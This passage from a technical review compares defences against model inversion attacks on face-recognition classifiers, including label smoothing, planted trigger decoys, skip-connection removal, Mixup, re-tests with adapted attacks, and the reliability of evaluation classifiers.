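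### Faces from two per cent of the pixels

In the third experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every training photograph before training the classifier. To choose the pixels, they put a layer in front of a ResNet that multiplies each pixel by an adjustable weight. They trained this network for 100 epochs (passes through the data), which gave each pixel a first weight. Then they trained again with a penalty equal to

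Σ (new weight of a pixel) / (first weight of the same pixel),

and set any pixel whose weight fell below a small threshold to zero. A pixel whose first weight was 0.5 adds 2 to the penalty for each unit of new weight, while one whose first weight was 0.01 adds 100. Pixels that had helped little in the first round therefore dropped out.

This produced one mask for all photographs, which kept 2.2% of the pixels for the ResNet-152. Torp and colleagues discarded the networks that had produced the mask and trained a new classifier on only the masked photographs. They compared it with the early-stopped network, which was trained on every pixel and had about the same test accuracy.

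| ResNet-152 on FaceScrub | Test accuracy | PPA attack accuracy | IF-GMI attack accuracy | FaceNet distance (PPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% of pixels deleted | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% | 0.819 |
| All pixels, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% | 0.852 |

Deleting pixels improved protection by four points on one measure but made the reconstructions slightly closer to the real faces on another. On a ResNet-18 with 97.2% of pixels deleted, PPA's attack accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 62.0% for the early-stopped network. In the ResNet-152 comparison, TL-DMI, which trains on complete photographs, reduced PPA's accuracy to 16.3%.

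This result suggests that hiding most of each picture may not protect the people in it, but it does not show that a network can leak what it never learned. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and the mask left about 1,100, as many as a 33 by 33 thumbnail. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly the same, so a thumbnail of that size can still show a recognisable face. The mask also kept the pixels that were most useful for telling these 530 people apart. The network's 91% test accuracy shows that it had enough information to identify them, and PPA's image generator supplied the skin and hair between the kept pixels.

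Wang and colleagues or Peng and colleagues could therefore argue that this experiment removed the wrong information. MID and BiDO aim to remove information the classifier does not need to identify people, whereas the mask kept information it does need. But if the information needed to identify people is also enough to reconstruct their faces, a defence that preserves it cannot rely on removing the rest.

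Random erasing hides far fewer pixels than were deleted in that experiment, and it protects much better. The two results need not conflict, because MIDRE hides a different part of the face each time, and over many epochs the network sees nearly all of it. The deleted-pixels result is evidence against the explanation that a network leaks less because it sees less of each photograph, but not against the mismatch explanation. Tran and colleagues also found that erasing random places balanced accuracy and privacy better than erasing fixed ones, which would be hard to explain if only the number of hidden pixels mattered. Torp and colleagues did not test random erasing.

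### Why the bounds for unbiased estimators do not help

The deleted pixels also test a family of privacy theorems. These theorems assume the attacker estimates the training data from the trained model, and they set a lower limit on the variance of the estimates. The limit comes from results such as the Cramér–Rao bound. Under that bound, the variance of an estimate is at least 1 divided by the Fisher information, which here measures how much the model would change if the hidden value changed. Guo and colleagues derived a limit of this kind for DP-SGD, which applies to estimates that are right on average.

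A deleted pixel has no influence on the trained model, so its Fisher information is zero and the lower bound on the variance is infinite, which is the strongest protection such a theorem can guarantee. The attack still produced pictures that the evaluation classifier assigned to the right person 59% of the time.

The theorems are correct, but they cover only unbiased estimators, which must be right on average whatever the true value is. Suppose a deleted pixel lies on Anna's cheek, and its true brightness is 150 on a 0–255 scale. An attacker who knows that cheeks in similar photographs average 140 can guess 140 every time. The guess has no variance and is only 10 off. But it would still be 140 if the true value were 30, so it is biased and the theorems do not apply to it. An image generator makes this kind of guess for the whole face. Torp and colleagues point out that one of the papers proving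 such bounds acknowledges that requiring an unbiased estimate amounts to forbidding the use of outside knowledge.

Torp and colleagues limit their criticism to inversion. The theorems bound the error in recovering each pixel's exact value, but PPA aims only for a likeness of the person. Such guarantees may be more useful against attacks that copy individual training images, for example from image generators. Bounds for biased estimators can take account of what the attacker already knows, but Torp and colleagues leave open how well these would work against inversion.

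## Negative label smoothing, trapdoors and Mixup: defences that lead the attack astray

Random erasing seems to work more by leading the attack to the wrong face than by hiding information. Several other defences do the same, some by design. The classifier still learns what people look like, but the attacker's search for a high score ends at a picture of someone else. Such a defence works only until the attacker finds a way to correct the search, and it can also mislead honest users of the classifier.

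### Labels that ask for more than certainty

In ordinary training, the label on Anna's photograph has a weight of 1 for her name and 0 for every other name. Label smoothing with a factor α changes Anna's weight to 1 − α + α/C and every other weight to α/C, where C is the number of names. With 530 names and α = 0.1, Anna's weight is about 0.9002 and the others are about 0.0002. With α = −0.05, Anna's weight is about 1.05 and the others are about −0.0001. The weights still add up to 1 in both cases.

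Training adjusts Anna's logit in proportion to the gap between her score and her weight in the label. With an ordinary label, the gap closes as her score approaches 1. With positive smoothing, the gap closes at 0.90, and training pushes any higher score back down. With negative smoothing, the gap never closes because a score cannot reach 1.05. Training therefore keeps raising Anna's logit and lowering the others.

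Suppose the classifier gives Anna a score of 0.9995 and each of the 529 wrong names one in a million. Ordinary training can then lower the loss by only another 0.0005. Under negative label smoothing, each further tenfold cut in the wrong scores lowers the loss by about 0.115, and the loss has no lower bound.

Positive smoothing is a common training technique that tends to improve accuracy and calibration. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, studied its effect on privacy. They began with a toy problem with three classes of points on a plane. The attack started from a point in one class and moved it until the network assigned it to another class with over 95% confidence. On an ordinarily trained network this took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With positive smoothing it took 3,113 steps and ended only 0.65 units away,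 because that network was confident only close to its training data. With negative smoothing the network was confident almost everywhere, so the attack succeeded after 53 steps, just across the class boundary and far from any training point.

They then ran PPA against ResNet-152 face classifiers trained with a smoothing factor of 0.1 for positive smoothing and −0.05 for negative. They started negative smoothing only after some epochs of ordinary training and increased it gradually, because it can otherwise disrupt early training.

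| Training | FaceScrub: test accuracy | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | CelebA: test accuracy | CelebA: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Positive smoothing | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Negative smoothing | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |
| MID | 91.1% | 92.0% | 80.4% | 78.0% |
| BiDO | 87.1% | 45.4% | 79.9% | 63.7% |

Attack accuracy on FaceScrub was already 94%, so positive smoothing could hardly raise it, but it did make the reconstructions more faithful, reducing their FaceNet distance from 0.71 to 0.63. Struppek and colleagues also trained a new classifier only on the reconstructions and tested it on the real training photographs. It recognised 61% of the photographs when the reconstructions came from the ordinary network, 71% with positive smoothing and 16.5% with negative smoothing. On CelebA, positive smoothing raised test accuracy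 by eight points, so some of the extra leakage there probably comes from the better classifier. Positive smoothing did the most harm when each person had few training photographs, while negative smoothing protected better when each person had many.

Struppek and colleagues examined each stage of the attack separately to find where it fails. Negative smoothing made the choice of starting faces worse and hardly affected the final selection. It weakened the attack most during optimisation, where the gradient kept changing direction and sometimes reversed from one step to the next. They also found that negative smoothing placed different people's photographs closer together in the network's second-to-last layer, and concluded that the gradient carried less clear information about each person. The toy problem suggests another explanation: the information is still there, but the attack's objective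 no longer drives the search for it.

### A planted decoy

A defender can also train the classifier to lead the attack to the wrong images. Two earlier defences, NetGuard and Data-Centric Defense, train it to label pictures of unrelated people as the protected person, but they need extra data and can protect only one person or a few. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) protects everyone the classifier recognises with a technique from backdoor attacks, in which someone secretly trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern.

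Trap-MID gives each name its own pattern, or trigger, the size of a whole photograph. To plant the triggers, the defender does the following at each training step:

1. Take a batch of photographs and draw a random name for each one.
2. Blend in that name's trigger, so that the result is 98% photograph and 2% trigger.
3. Train the classifier to recognise the original photographs correctly and to answer with the drawn name for the blended ones. The second task has a fifth of the total weight.
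4. Train a discriminator to tell blended photographs from untouched ones, and adjust the triggers so that they fool it but still work on the classifier.

The blending changes a pixel's brightness by at most five levels out of 255, so a man's photograph with Anna's trigger in it looks unchanged, but the network gives it a high score for Anna. Training with random crops, flips and rotations teaches the network to respond to the trigger even after the alterations that attacks usually apply.

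An inversion attack looks for a realistic face with a high score for Anna, and almost any face with her trigger now qualifies. Liu and Chen support this with an inequality built on the predictive power defined by Zhang and colleagues in their work on the generative attack. Let δ be the amount by which the classifier's average log score for triggered faces exceeds its average log score for the person's real photographs, and let ε measure how much less natural the triggered faces are. Here ε has nothing to do with the privacy budget. An attacker who applies Bayes' rule to the classifier then arrives at probabilities that satisfy

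average log p(triggered face | name) ≥ average log p(real face | name) + δ − ε.

If triggered faces typically score 0.99 and Anna's own photographs 0.80, δ is ln(0.99/0.80), or about 0.21. Triggered faces are then the more likely answer if ε is below 0.21. The inequality explains why a trigger should be both effective and hard to see. However, it applies to an ideal attacker, and Liu and Chen do not claim that it guarantees that an attack will fail.

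They tested the defence on VGG16 networks trained on CelebA and averaged the results over five training runs. The LOMMA column gives results for LOMMA's improved version of KEDMI.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Original generative attack | KEDMI | PLG-MI | LOMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 14.3% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 79.5% |
| BiDO | 79.0% | 4.9% | 34.8% | 89.2% | 63.6% |
| Negative smoothing | 82.0% | 7.8% | 32.5% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
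| Trap-MID | 81.4% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 6.2% | 61.3% |
| Trap-MID and negative smoothing | 77.1% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 42.5% |

There is good evidence that the decoy, rather than general damage to the classifier, misled PLG-MI. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary photographs found triggers in 79% of PLG-MI's reconstructions. Liu and Chen also measured how many of the faces produced by the attack's generator were closer to the private photographs than to the public ones. The share was 77% against the undefended network and 30% against Trap-MID, which is close to the 26.5% for a generator that had never used the classifier.

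LOMMA did much better because it also attacks imitations of the classifier, which it trains on ordinary public photographs. The photographs contain no triggers, so the imitations learn the faces but little of the decoy. The same column and the one before it also show that negative smoothing did little against PLG-MI and LOMMA, which work on the raw logits instead of the scores, although both attacks are older than the defence.

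Trap-MID is also sensitive to its settings. PLG-MI's success rate was 94% when the trigger made up 5% of the blend and 2% when it made up 3%. With the default settings, PPA reached 66% on a ResNet-152 trained on high-resolution CelebA photographs, against 81% without a defence. After Liu and Chen retuned the trigger strength and training weights for that network, PPA fell to 0.25%, while test accuracy was 83.8% instead of 86.8%. Zhang and Lan used published settings on FaceScrub and measured 70.4% attack success, against 85.9% without a defence. An owner therefore has to tune the defence for each network. Training also takes longer, 75 minutes instead of 15 for the VGG16.

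An attacker who knows about the triggers can also avoid them. Liu and Chen adapted PLG-MI to do this, which brought attack accuracy back up to 70–74% when the public and private photographs came from the same collection.

The trigger is a security risk, because anyone who learns Anna's pattern can add it to their own photograph and be recognised as her. Every classifier of this kind is already open to adversarial examples, but Trap-MID adds a ready-made pattern that works on any face. An attacker with the model's parameters could probably recover the pattern.

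### Networks without their last shortcuts

Deep networks usually contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block computes g(z) from its input z, the next block receives z + g(z). A gradient travelling back through the block is multiplied by 1 + g′, where g′ is the slope of g. If g′ is 0.1 in each of three blocks, the gradient is multiplied by 1.33 in total with skip connections and by 0.001 without them.

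Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, reasoned that skip connections must help an attacker who follows gradients. In experiments on FaceScrub, they removed the connections from one of a network's four stages at a time, retrained it, and attacked it with PPA. In most of the networks, removing them from the last stage hindered the attack most, and they called this defence RoLSS. Because it can lower test accuracy, they also tried weakening the last stage's connections to 20% of their normal strength in ResNets and 1% in DenseNets, which concatenate earlier outputs instead of adding them.

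| Network | Last-stage skip connections | Test accuracy | PPA attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | intact | 94.9% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-101 | weakened | 93.8% | 71.1% |
| ResNet-101 | removed | 92.4% | 58.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | intact | 94.7% | 78.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | weakened | 91.7% | 56.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | removed | 86.9% | 24.5% |
| DenseNet-169 | intact | 94.3% | 77.2% |
| DenseNet-169 | weakened | 93.0% | 61.0% |
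| DenseNet-169 | removed | 72.1% | 6.8% |

On the ResNet-101, attack accuracy was 67.1% with BiDO and test accuracy was 90.3%, so RoLSS did better on both measures. The 6.8% attack accuracy on the DenseNet-169 comes from a classifier that had lost 22 points of test accuracy. To separate the effect of removing skip connections from that of lower test accuracy, Koh and colleagues also compared networks saved at points in training where their test accuracy matched. Removing the connections still lowered attack accuracy by 10 to 15 points on networks whose connections add outputs, and by 30 to 35 points on networks whose connections concatenate them.

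Two of their other findings do not fit the idea that the attack gets too little gradient. PPA pushed the score for the targeted person close to 1 whether or not the ResNet-101 had its last skip connections, so the gradient was strong enough to finish the search. Without those connections, the search ended more often at someone else's face. They also tested RepVGG, a method that trains a network with skip connections and then merges them into the other layers, leaving a plain network that computes the same thing. Attack accuracy on one such network was 85.2% before the merge and 86.1% after it.

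The second result was inevitable, because the gradient that reaches the image depends only on the function the network computes, and the merger does not change that function. Skip connections therefore matter because they affect what the network learns during training. A network trained without them in its last stage learns to score faces in a way that makes it easier for the wrong face to get a high score.

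### Near-certainty about strangers

Zhang and Lan looked for a common reason why attacks on defended networks reach high scores without finding the right face. An attack starts from random faces made by an image generator, which are unfamiliar to the classifier. The classifier's response to unfamiliar faces therefore affects the path of the search.

They measured this as out-of-distribution confidence, which is the classifier's highest score for each photograph of a person not on the list, averaged over all such photographs. The classifiers were ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, and the strangers' photographs came from CelebA.

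| Network | Mean confidence on strangers | Strangers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known people's photographs | Chance that a known person's photograph outscores a stranger's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.42 | 19.4% | 93.4% |
| BiDO | 0.60 | 23.0% | 94.5% |
| MIDRE | 0.88 | 27.8% | 89.5% |
| Negative smoothing | 0.90 | 97.6% | 93.7% |

They then trained eight versions of each defence, with different strengths but similar test accuracy. Within each defence, the versions that made more confident predictions on people outside the training set resisted PPA better, with correlations between confidence and attack success of −0.91 to −0.96.

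To see how confidence could stop an attack, Zhang and Lan tracked the target's score, the size of the gradient and the distance to the person's real photographs at every step. On the undefended network, the score rose gradually as the distance shrank. On the defended networks, the score reached almost 1 while the face was still far from the target. The loss was then nearly as low as it could go, so the gradient faded and the face stopped improving. Zhang and Lan call this premature saturation, which also stopped the point in the toy problem after 53 steps.

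Other defences do not need high confidence on strangers. On FaceScrub, TL-DMI held PPA to 25.9% with a mean confidence on strangers of 0.48. Trap-MID's mean confidence on strangers was 0.35, lower than the undefended network's.

### Changing the confidence and nothing else

A correlation across eight versions does not prove that confidence causes the protection, because a stronger defence might change both. Zhang and Lan therefore changed the confidence of trained networks directly by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax function. Suppose the list has only two names and Anna's logit is 4 higher than Bea's. Anna's score is then 0.98. With T = 4 the difference falls to 1 and her score to 0.73, and with T = 0.5 the difference rises to 8 and her score to 0.9997. Anna stays ahead for any positive T, so no label changes and test accuracy stays the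 same.

Raising T from 4 to 35 on defended networks lowered their mean confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised PPA's attack accuracy from 29% to 84%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the starting accuracy as 24%, and it reports one series of numbers for three defended models.) Sharpening the undefended network with T below 1 raised its confidence on strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

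This is much stronger evidence than the correlation. Dividing the logits by 35 cannot restore information that training had removed, so most of what the attacker needed must already have been in the defended networks. That counts against the idea that negative smoothing works by blurring the differences between people. Some protection did remain, because at T = 35 the attack reached 84% on the defended networks and 90% on the undefended one, even though the defended networks were slightly less sure about strangers.

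The test also shows that these defences resemble confidence masking. As T approaches zero, the top name's score goes to 1 and all the others go to 0, which is what a label-only service releases. A network that gives nearly all the score to one name for every face partly does the same, but through its parameters instead of a filter on its output. Like a filter, overconfidence stops protecting the network once the parameters leak, because the attacker can then divide the logits by any T. The attacker does not need to know which defence the owner used, since the scores of a few hundred random generated faces would show that the network is overconfident.

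An attacker who sees only the scores is in a worse position, because they can recover the differences between logits by taking logarithms only if the service reports enough decimal places to distinguish 0.9999 from 0.99999. Saturated scores do not hinder a label-only attacker, because the labels do not depend on T. In Liu and Chen's tests, BREP-MI succeeded for 52% of the people it targeted on a network with negative smoothing and 65% on an undefended network, whose test accuracy was six points higher.

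### The cost that test accuracy misses

Test accuracy is measured only on people the classifier was trained to recognise, and it ignores how high the winning score is. A defence can therefore make the classifier nearly certain that every stranger is one of those people without lowering its test accuracy.

This matters to clients who rely on a confidence threshold to reject strangers. The undefended network gives strangers an average confidence of 0.42, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject many of them. A network that gives them 0.90 would accept most of them as somebody else. Zhang and Lan show examples in which a defended model matches an unfamiliar face to a known person with near-certainty. On a police watchlist, such a match could make an innocent person a suspect.

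The table above suggests that the damage depends on the defence and on where the owner sets the threshold. With negative label smoothing, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of known people's photographs also accepts almost every stranger's. A known person's photograph still scores higher than a stranger's 94% of the time, as on the undefended network, so a stricter threshold could reject most strangers but would also reject more genuine photographs. BiDO hardly changed either measure on this network, although it raised the average confidence. The owner would have to reset the threshold using photographs of strangers, and a client who kept an old threshold would get no warning that it had stopped working.

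*Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the team that developed BiDO, reports that the defence made a CelebA classifier worse at telling known people from strangers. The chance that a known person's photograph outscores a stranger's fell from 89.5% to 81.2%. The paper attributes the drop to the penalty that makes the network discard detail. The network keeps the details that distinguish known people from one another, because the training loss rewards that, but gradually loses those that distinguish them from strangers.

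Peng and colleagues' remedy, BiDO+, adds a second phase of training that also uses a large set of images from outside the network's classes. An extra loss term trains the network to distinguish these images from those in its classes, for example by lowering its confidence on them. They found that the effect carried over to kinds of outside images that were not used in training.

Zhang and Lan's own tests confirm that BiDO+ makes the network less confident on people outside its training data, but they give mixed evidence of how well it protects against attacks. These are the results for a ResNet-152 attacked with PPA.

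| Defence | FaceScrub: confidence on strangers | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | CelebA: confidence on strangers | CelebA: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 85.9% | 0.45 | 73.3% |
| BiDO | 0.60 | 49.4% | 0.62 | 19.2% |
| BiDO+ | 0.22 | 52.4% | 0.24 | 36.2% |

On FaceScrub, BiDO+ kept nearly all of BiDO's protection, so overconfidence cannot have been the main source of that protection there. On CelebA, attack accuracy almost doubled, but test accuracy also rose from 81.8% to 85.8%, which may account for part of the increase.

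### Mixup

Zhang and Lan propose an alternative that needs no photographs of strangers. Mixup is an older training technique that shows the network blends of two photographs and asks for a matching blend of the labels:

x = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂ and y = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂.

With λ = 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in Anna's photograph and 100 in Bea's becomes 170, and the label gives Anna 0.7 and Bea 0.3. The trainer draws a new λ for each blend from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α is a Mixup setting, not the smoothing factor. Zhang and Lan used α = 2.5, so most values of λ fall between about 0.3 and 0.7 and the network learns mainly from heavily blended faces.

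| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, without and with Mixup | PPA attack accuracy, without and with Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 96.39%, 94.64% | 85.93%, 10.93% |
| DenseNet-121, FaceScrub | 97.11%, 97.75% | 90.06%, 17.20% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 91.78%, 87.67% | 73.26%, 19.01% |
| DenseNet-121, CelebA | 89.91%, 89.34% | 65.07%, 27.20% |

Confidence on strangers fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on the first network and from 0.45 to 0.41 on the third. PPDG-MI, which retrains the image generator during the attack, did little better than PPA, with an attack accuracy of 12.3% on the first network. Across the four rows and both attacks, Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight cases. The exception was PPA on the last network, where another defence lowered attack accuracy to 21.4% but had a test accuracy of only 75.9%. Zhang and Lan chose the Mixup setting on the first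 network and reused it for the others, which makes it less likely that the results are due to tuning.

Soft labels alone do not explain Mixup's effect. Positive smoothing also softens labels, yet PPA reached 86.3% on a network trained with it. The two techniques also arrange faces differently inside the network. Positive smoothing packed each person's photographs together and increased the average distance between different people from 0.48 to 0.93, while Mixup spread each person's photographs out and reduced that distance to 0.37. Blending the pictures therefore seems to be the essential part of Mixup.

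It is less clear why this should stop an attack. Premature saturation cannot be the reason, because a Mixup network is less confident than an undefended one on faces of people outside its training set. Zhang and Lan found that the gradients were smaller and that the search ended further from the target, and they suggest that blending weakens the signals that distinguish one person from another. But an attacker can often compensate for small gradients by taking larger steps.

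Mixup makes a network somewhat less resistant to adversarial examples, though far less so than the method of Torp and colleagues, which trains a network to rely on patterns people cannot see. Zhang and Lan measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still labels correctly after small changes chosen to cause errors. With changes limited to 0.0005 per pixel value, it fell from 84.7% to 75.6% with Mixup on the first network, and to zero with Torp and colleagues' method.

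All of these attacks on Mixup used their standard settings, including PPA's usual loss, and none used larger steps. When Smith and colleagues changed the loss and made the initial steps ten times larger, attack accuracy against their own Mixup network on FaceScrub rose from 48.8% to 90.6%.

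## The 2026 re-tests with adapted attacks

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues attacked 13 kinds of classifier, including the Mixup network whose protection collapsed. The others were an undefended network, two networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, and nine defended ones, among them MID, BiDO, TL-DMI, MIDRE, RoLSS, negative smoothing and Trap-MID. Each kind came in four versions: a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-169 trained on FaceScrub, and the same two architectures trained on CelebA. Smith and colleagues had every network's parameters and ran PPA with its usual image generator against 100 people per network, changing only the attack's loss and learning rate.

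### A new loss and longer steps

PPA normally uses the hyperbolic distance as its loss. Smith and colleagues replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy in one version of the attack, and in another with cross-entropy under negative label smoothing, which the defence also uses in training. The ordinary cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 1, and is −0.001 at a score of 0.999. With a smoothing factor of −0.05, the gradient is about −0.051 at the same score and never reaches zero.

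Smith and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05, then lowered it in stages during the 50 steps. PPA uses the Adam optimiser, which moves each number in the latent code by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether the slope is steep or shallow. Fifty steps of 0.005 add up to 0.25, so a search that begins far from the target may end before reaching it.

The table shows results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. The last column gives the best result from the standard attack and the two new versions.

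| Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, standard PPA | Attack accuracy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Negative smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |

Both attack columns describe the same trained networks. Whatever the adapted attacks recovered was therefore already in the parameters when the standard attack failed.

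Premature saturation and planted triggers both mislead an attack's search without removing information about the training data from the network. A different loss or a longer step changes the search path but not the network. Attack accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on leakage, because an attack can fail even when the network leaks.

Smith and colleagues also plotted the gradients that reached the picture during the standard attack. On the negatively smoothed network, the gradients traced the eyes, nose and mouth, although the attack seldom succeeded. On the Trap-MID network, they were sparse and looked much less like a face, yet the adapted attack reached 87.3%. An owner therefore cannot tell from such plots whether a network is safe.

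In research on adversarial examples, defences also repeatedly looked strong against a fixed attack and then failed against attacks adapted to them. Developers of inversion defences have tried some adapted attacks, but not consistently. Struppek and colleagues tested negative smoothing against other losses and other learning rates, but Smith and colleagues point out that these tests never combined cross-entropy with a higher learning rate, and so missed the weakness. Tran and colleagues tested MIDRE against an attacker who took the erasing into account, and this did not help the attack. But the new loss and longer steps raised attack accuracy on a MIDRE network from 45.6% to 70.4%.

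### How much protection was left

Attack accuracy on the negatively smoothed network rose more than sixfold under the adapted attack, but it also rose on the undefended network. It is fairer to compare each defence with the undefended network under the same attack. On FaceScrub, the gap in attack accuracy shrank from 72 points to 28 for negative smoothing, from 42 to 10 for Trap-MID, and from 34 to 6 for Mixup. TL-DMI kept much more of its protection, with its gap falling from 67 points to 51. The gap for MID fell from 43 to 38, and the gap for RoLSS stayed at about 34, although the RoLSS network had also lost almost six points of test accuracy.

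The ranking changed on CelebA. Under the adapted attacks, leakage rose only from 34.0% to 35.9% with negative smoothing, but from 45.9% to 69.5% for the undefended network. MID leaked more than the undefended network, at 78.1%, and Mixup rose from 25.6% to 66.8%, almost level with it. A defence that works on one face dataset can fail on the other, and the architecture also matters. On a FaceScrub DenseNet-169, leakage with negative smoothing rose from 20.8% to 83.9%.

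A real attacker has no evaluation classifier, so cannot pick the best of the three attacks afterwards. But the version with negative smoothing in its loss beat the standard attack on 25 of the 26 ResNet-152 networks, so an attacker who always used it would have done almost as well.

The changes did not work well with IF-GMI, the attack that also adjusts the generator's intermediate layers. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152 networks, they raised its attack accuracy only for negative smoothing (from 8.7% to 53.2%) and, slightly, for the two versions of RoLSS. Against the undefended network, they lowered it from 97.6% to 90.8%. Smith and colleagues did not tune the factor of ten they chose for the learning rate, and they suggest that other factors might work better. IF-GMI with its usual settings already reached 76.1% on Mixup and 77.4% on MIDRE, far above standard PPA, so PPA alone is not a hard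 test of a defence.

All of these attackers had white-box access, and all the images were celebrity faces from two datasets. The new loss works through the gradient, which an attacker who sees only scores or labels cannot compute directly. Smith and colleagues tested neither such attackers nor classifiers for anything other than faces.

### Two different Mixup networks

The Mixup network collapsed in these re-tests, whereas Zhang and Lan ranked Mixup first in November 2026 after standard PPA reached only 10.9% on the same architecture and dataset. The two teams trained with very different amounts of mixing, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

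Smith and colleagues set α, which controls how evenly Mixup blends two photographs, to 0.4. At that setting, nearly half of all blends are at least 90% one photograph and only about 22% fall between 30:70 and 70:30, so their network learned largely from almost unaltered faces. Zhang and Lan used 2.5 and also tested 2.0. At 2.5, about 3% of blends are at least 90% one photograph and about 63% fall between 30:70 and 70:30.

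Zhang and Lan's heavily mixed network scored 1.8 points lower in test accuracy than their undefended one, whereas the lightly mixed network scored 2.8 points higher than its own baseline. But heavy mixing resisted the standard attack much better than light mixing, so the 90.6% for light mixing cannot be assumed to apply to it. The 10.9% does not show that heavy mixing would survive an adapted attack either, because Zhang and Lan ran only standard attacks.

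To settle most of this, researchers could train Mixup networks at several values of α from 0.4 to 2.5, with everything else equal, and attack each one with both new losses, several learning rates and IF-GMI. If attack accuracy stayed low at α = 2.5, heavy mixing would be a real defence. If it rose towards the undefended figure, the November result would be due to another failed search.

### Who decides that a face is right

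Every figure so far depends on an evaluation classifier. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes attack accuracy as an automated proxy for human evaluation. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to check how closely it matches human evaluation.

Smith and colleagues trained a second Inception-v3 network to recognise the same people, using photographs altered to cause errors. This method, adversarial training, pushes a network to rely on features that survive small changes. They then ran both networks on the same saved reconstructions from the standard attack.

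| Attacked ResNet-152 (FaceScrub) | Ordinary evaluation classifier | Adversarially trained one |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 33.1% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training, stronger version | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Strong adversarial training halves the measured leakage when the ordinary classifier is used and doubles it when the second is used. The second classifier is a little less accurate on real photographs (93.3% against 96.9%), but that cannot explain gaps of 36 and 47 points.

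Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier as the truth, but argue that the ordinary one understates leakage from networks that rely on visible features. Distances measured with FaceNet, a separate network, offer some support. With a milder version of adversarial training, the reconstructions were closer to the real photographs than those from the undefended network (0.758 against 0.806), although the ordinary classifier scored them lower. With the stronger version they were slightly farther away, at 0.849. Another possible reason for the 90.1% is that an evaluation classifier may share quirks with a network trained in the same way, and so accept its reconstructions too easily.

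*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* argues that such shared quirks inflate most published results. It replaces the evaluation classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that can answer questions about images. The researchers showed Gemini each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they depicted the same person. On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered yes for 94% of matching sets and 4% of non-matching sets.

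Attack accuracy was much lower when measured by Gemini's answers than by the usual method. For PPA on an undefended FaceScrub ResNet-152, it fell from 86.8% to 30.3%. No attack reached 80% by Gemini's answers in any of the 27 combinations of attack, network and dataset. The most extreme drop was for IF-GMI with a generator trained on faces from works of art, from 72.5% to 1.6%.

The researchers attribute the difference to adversarial features, patterns that trigger the target's label and carry over to the evaluation classifier because it learned the same task from the same photographs. To test this, they ran that classifier on reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. It accepted 89% of them, but only 0.9% of random strangers' photographs paired with random names. However, some of the 89% could be near misses rather than adversarial patterns, because the attack was aiming at the target and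 a rejected reconstruction may still share that person's jaw or hairline. The strangers' photographs were not aimed at anyone, so they don't control for this.

Gemini matched human judgement better than the usual classifier did. Four raters looked at each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Of the pictures people had rejected, the usual classifier accepted 43.7% and Gemini 15.1%. The classifier's 43.7% is only about half the error rate that the researchers calculated for PPA on FaceScrub with Gemini as the reference. The human sample covered several attacks and left out the pictures that divided the raters, which may explain part of the difference.

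Gemini also changed the ranking of defences. These figures are for PPA with its standard settings on ResNet-101 networks trained on FaceScrub.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Usual evaluation classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 84.7% | 28.7% |
| TL-DMI | 92.5% | 34.2% | 25.1% |
| RoLSS | 93.0% | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Negative smoothing | 92.2% | 16.6% | 10.5% |

TL-DMI cut attack accuracy by 50 points when measured with the usual evaluation classifier, but by less than four when measured with Gemini. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* suggests an explanation. The early layers of a TL-DMI network were never trained on the private faces, while every layer of the evaluation classifier was, so the network's quirks may no longer carry over to the classifier. If so, much of TL-DMI's apparent protection comes from fewer false positives rather than fewer recognisable faces.

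Smith and colleagues did not use Gemini or human raters, so some of the rise under their adapted attacks could also be false positives. The FaceNet distances suggest that likeness improved as well, though. On the negatively smoothed network, the distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796, slightly below the undefended network's distance under standard PPA.

### Networks that are easy to fool leak less

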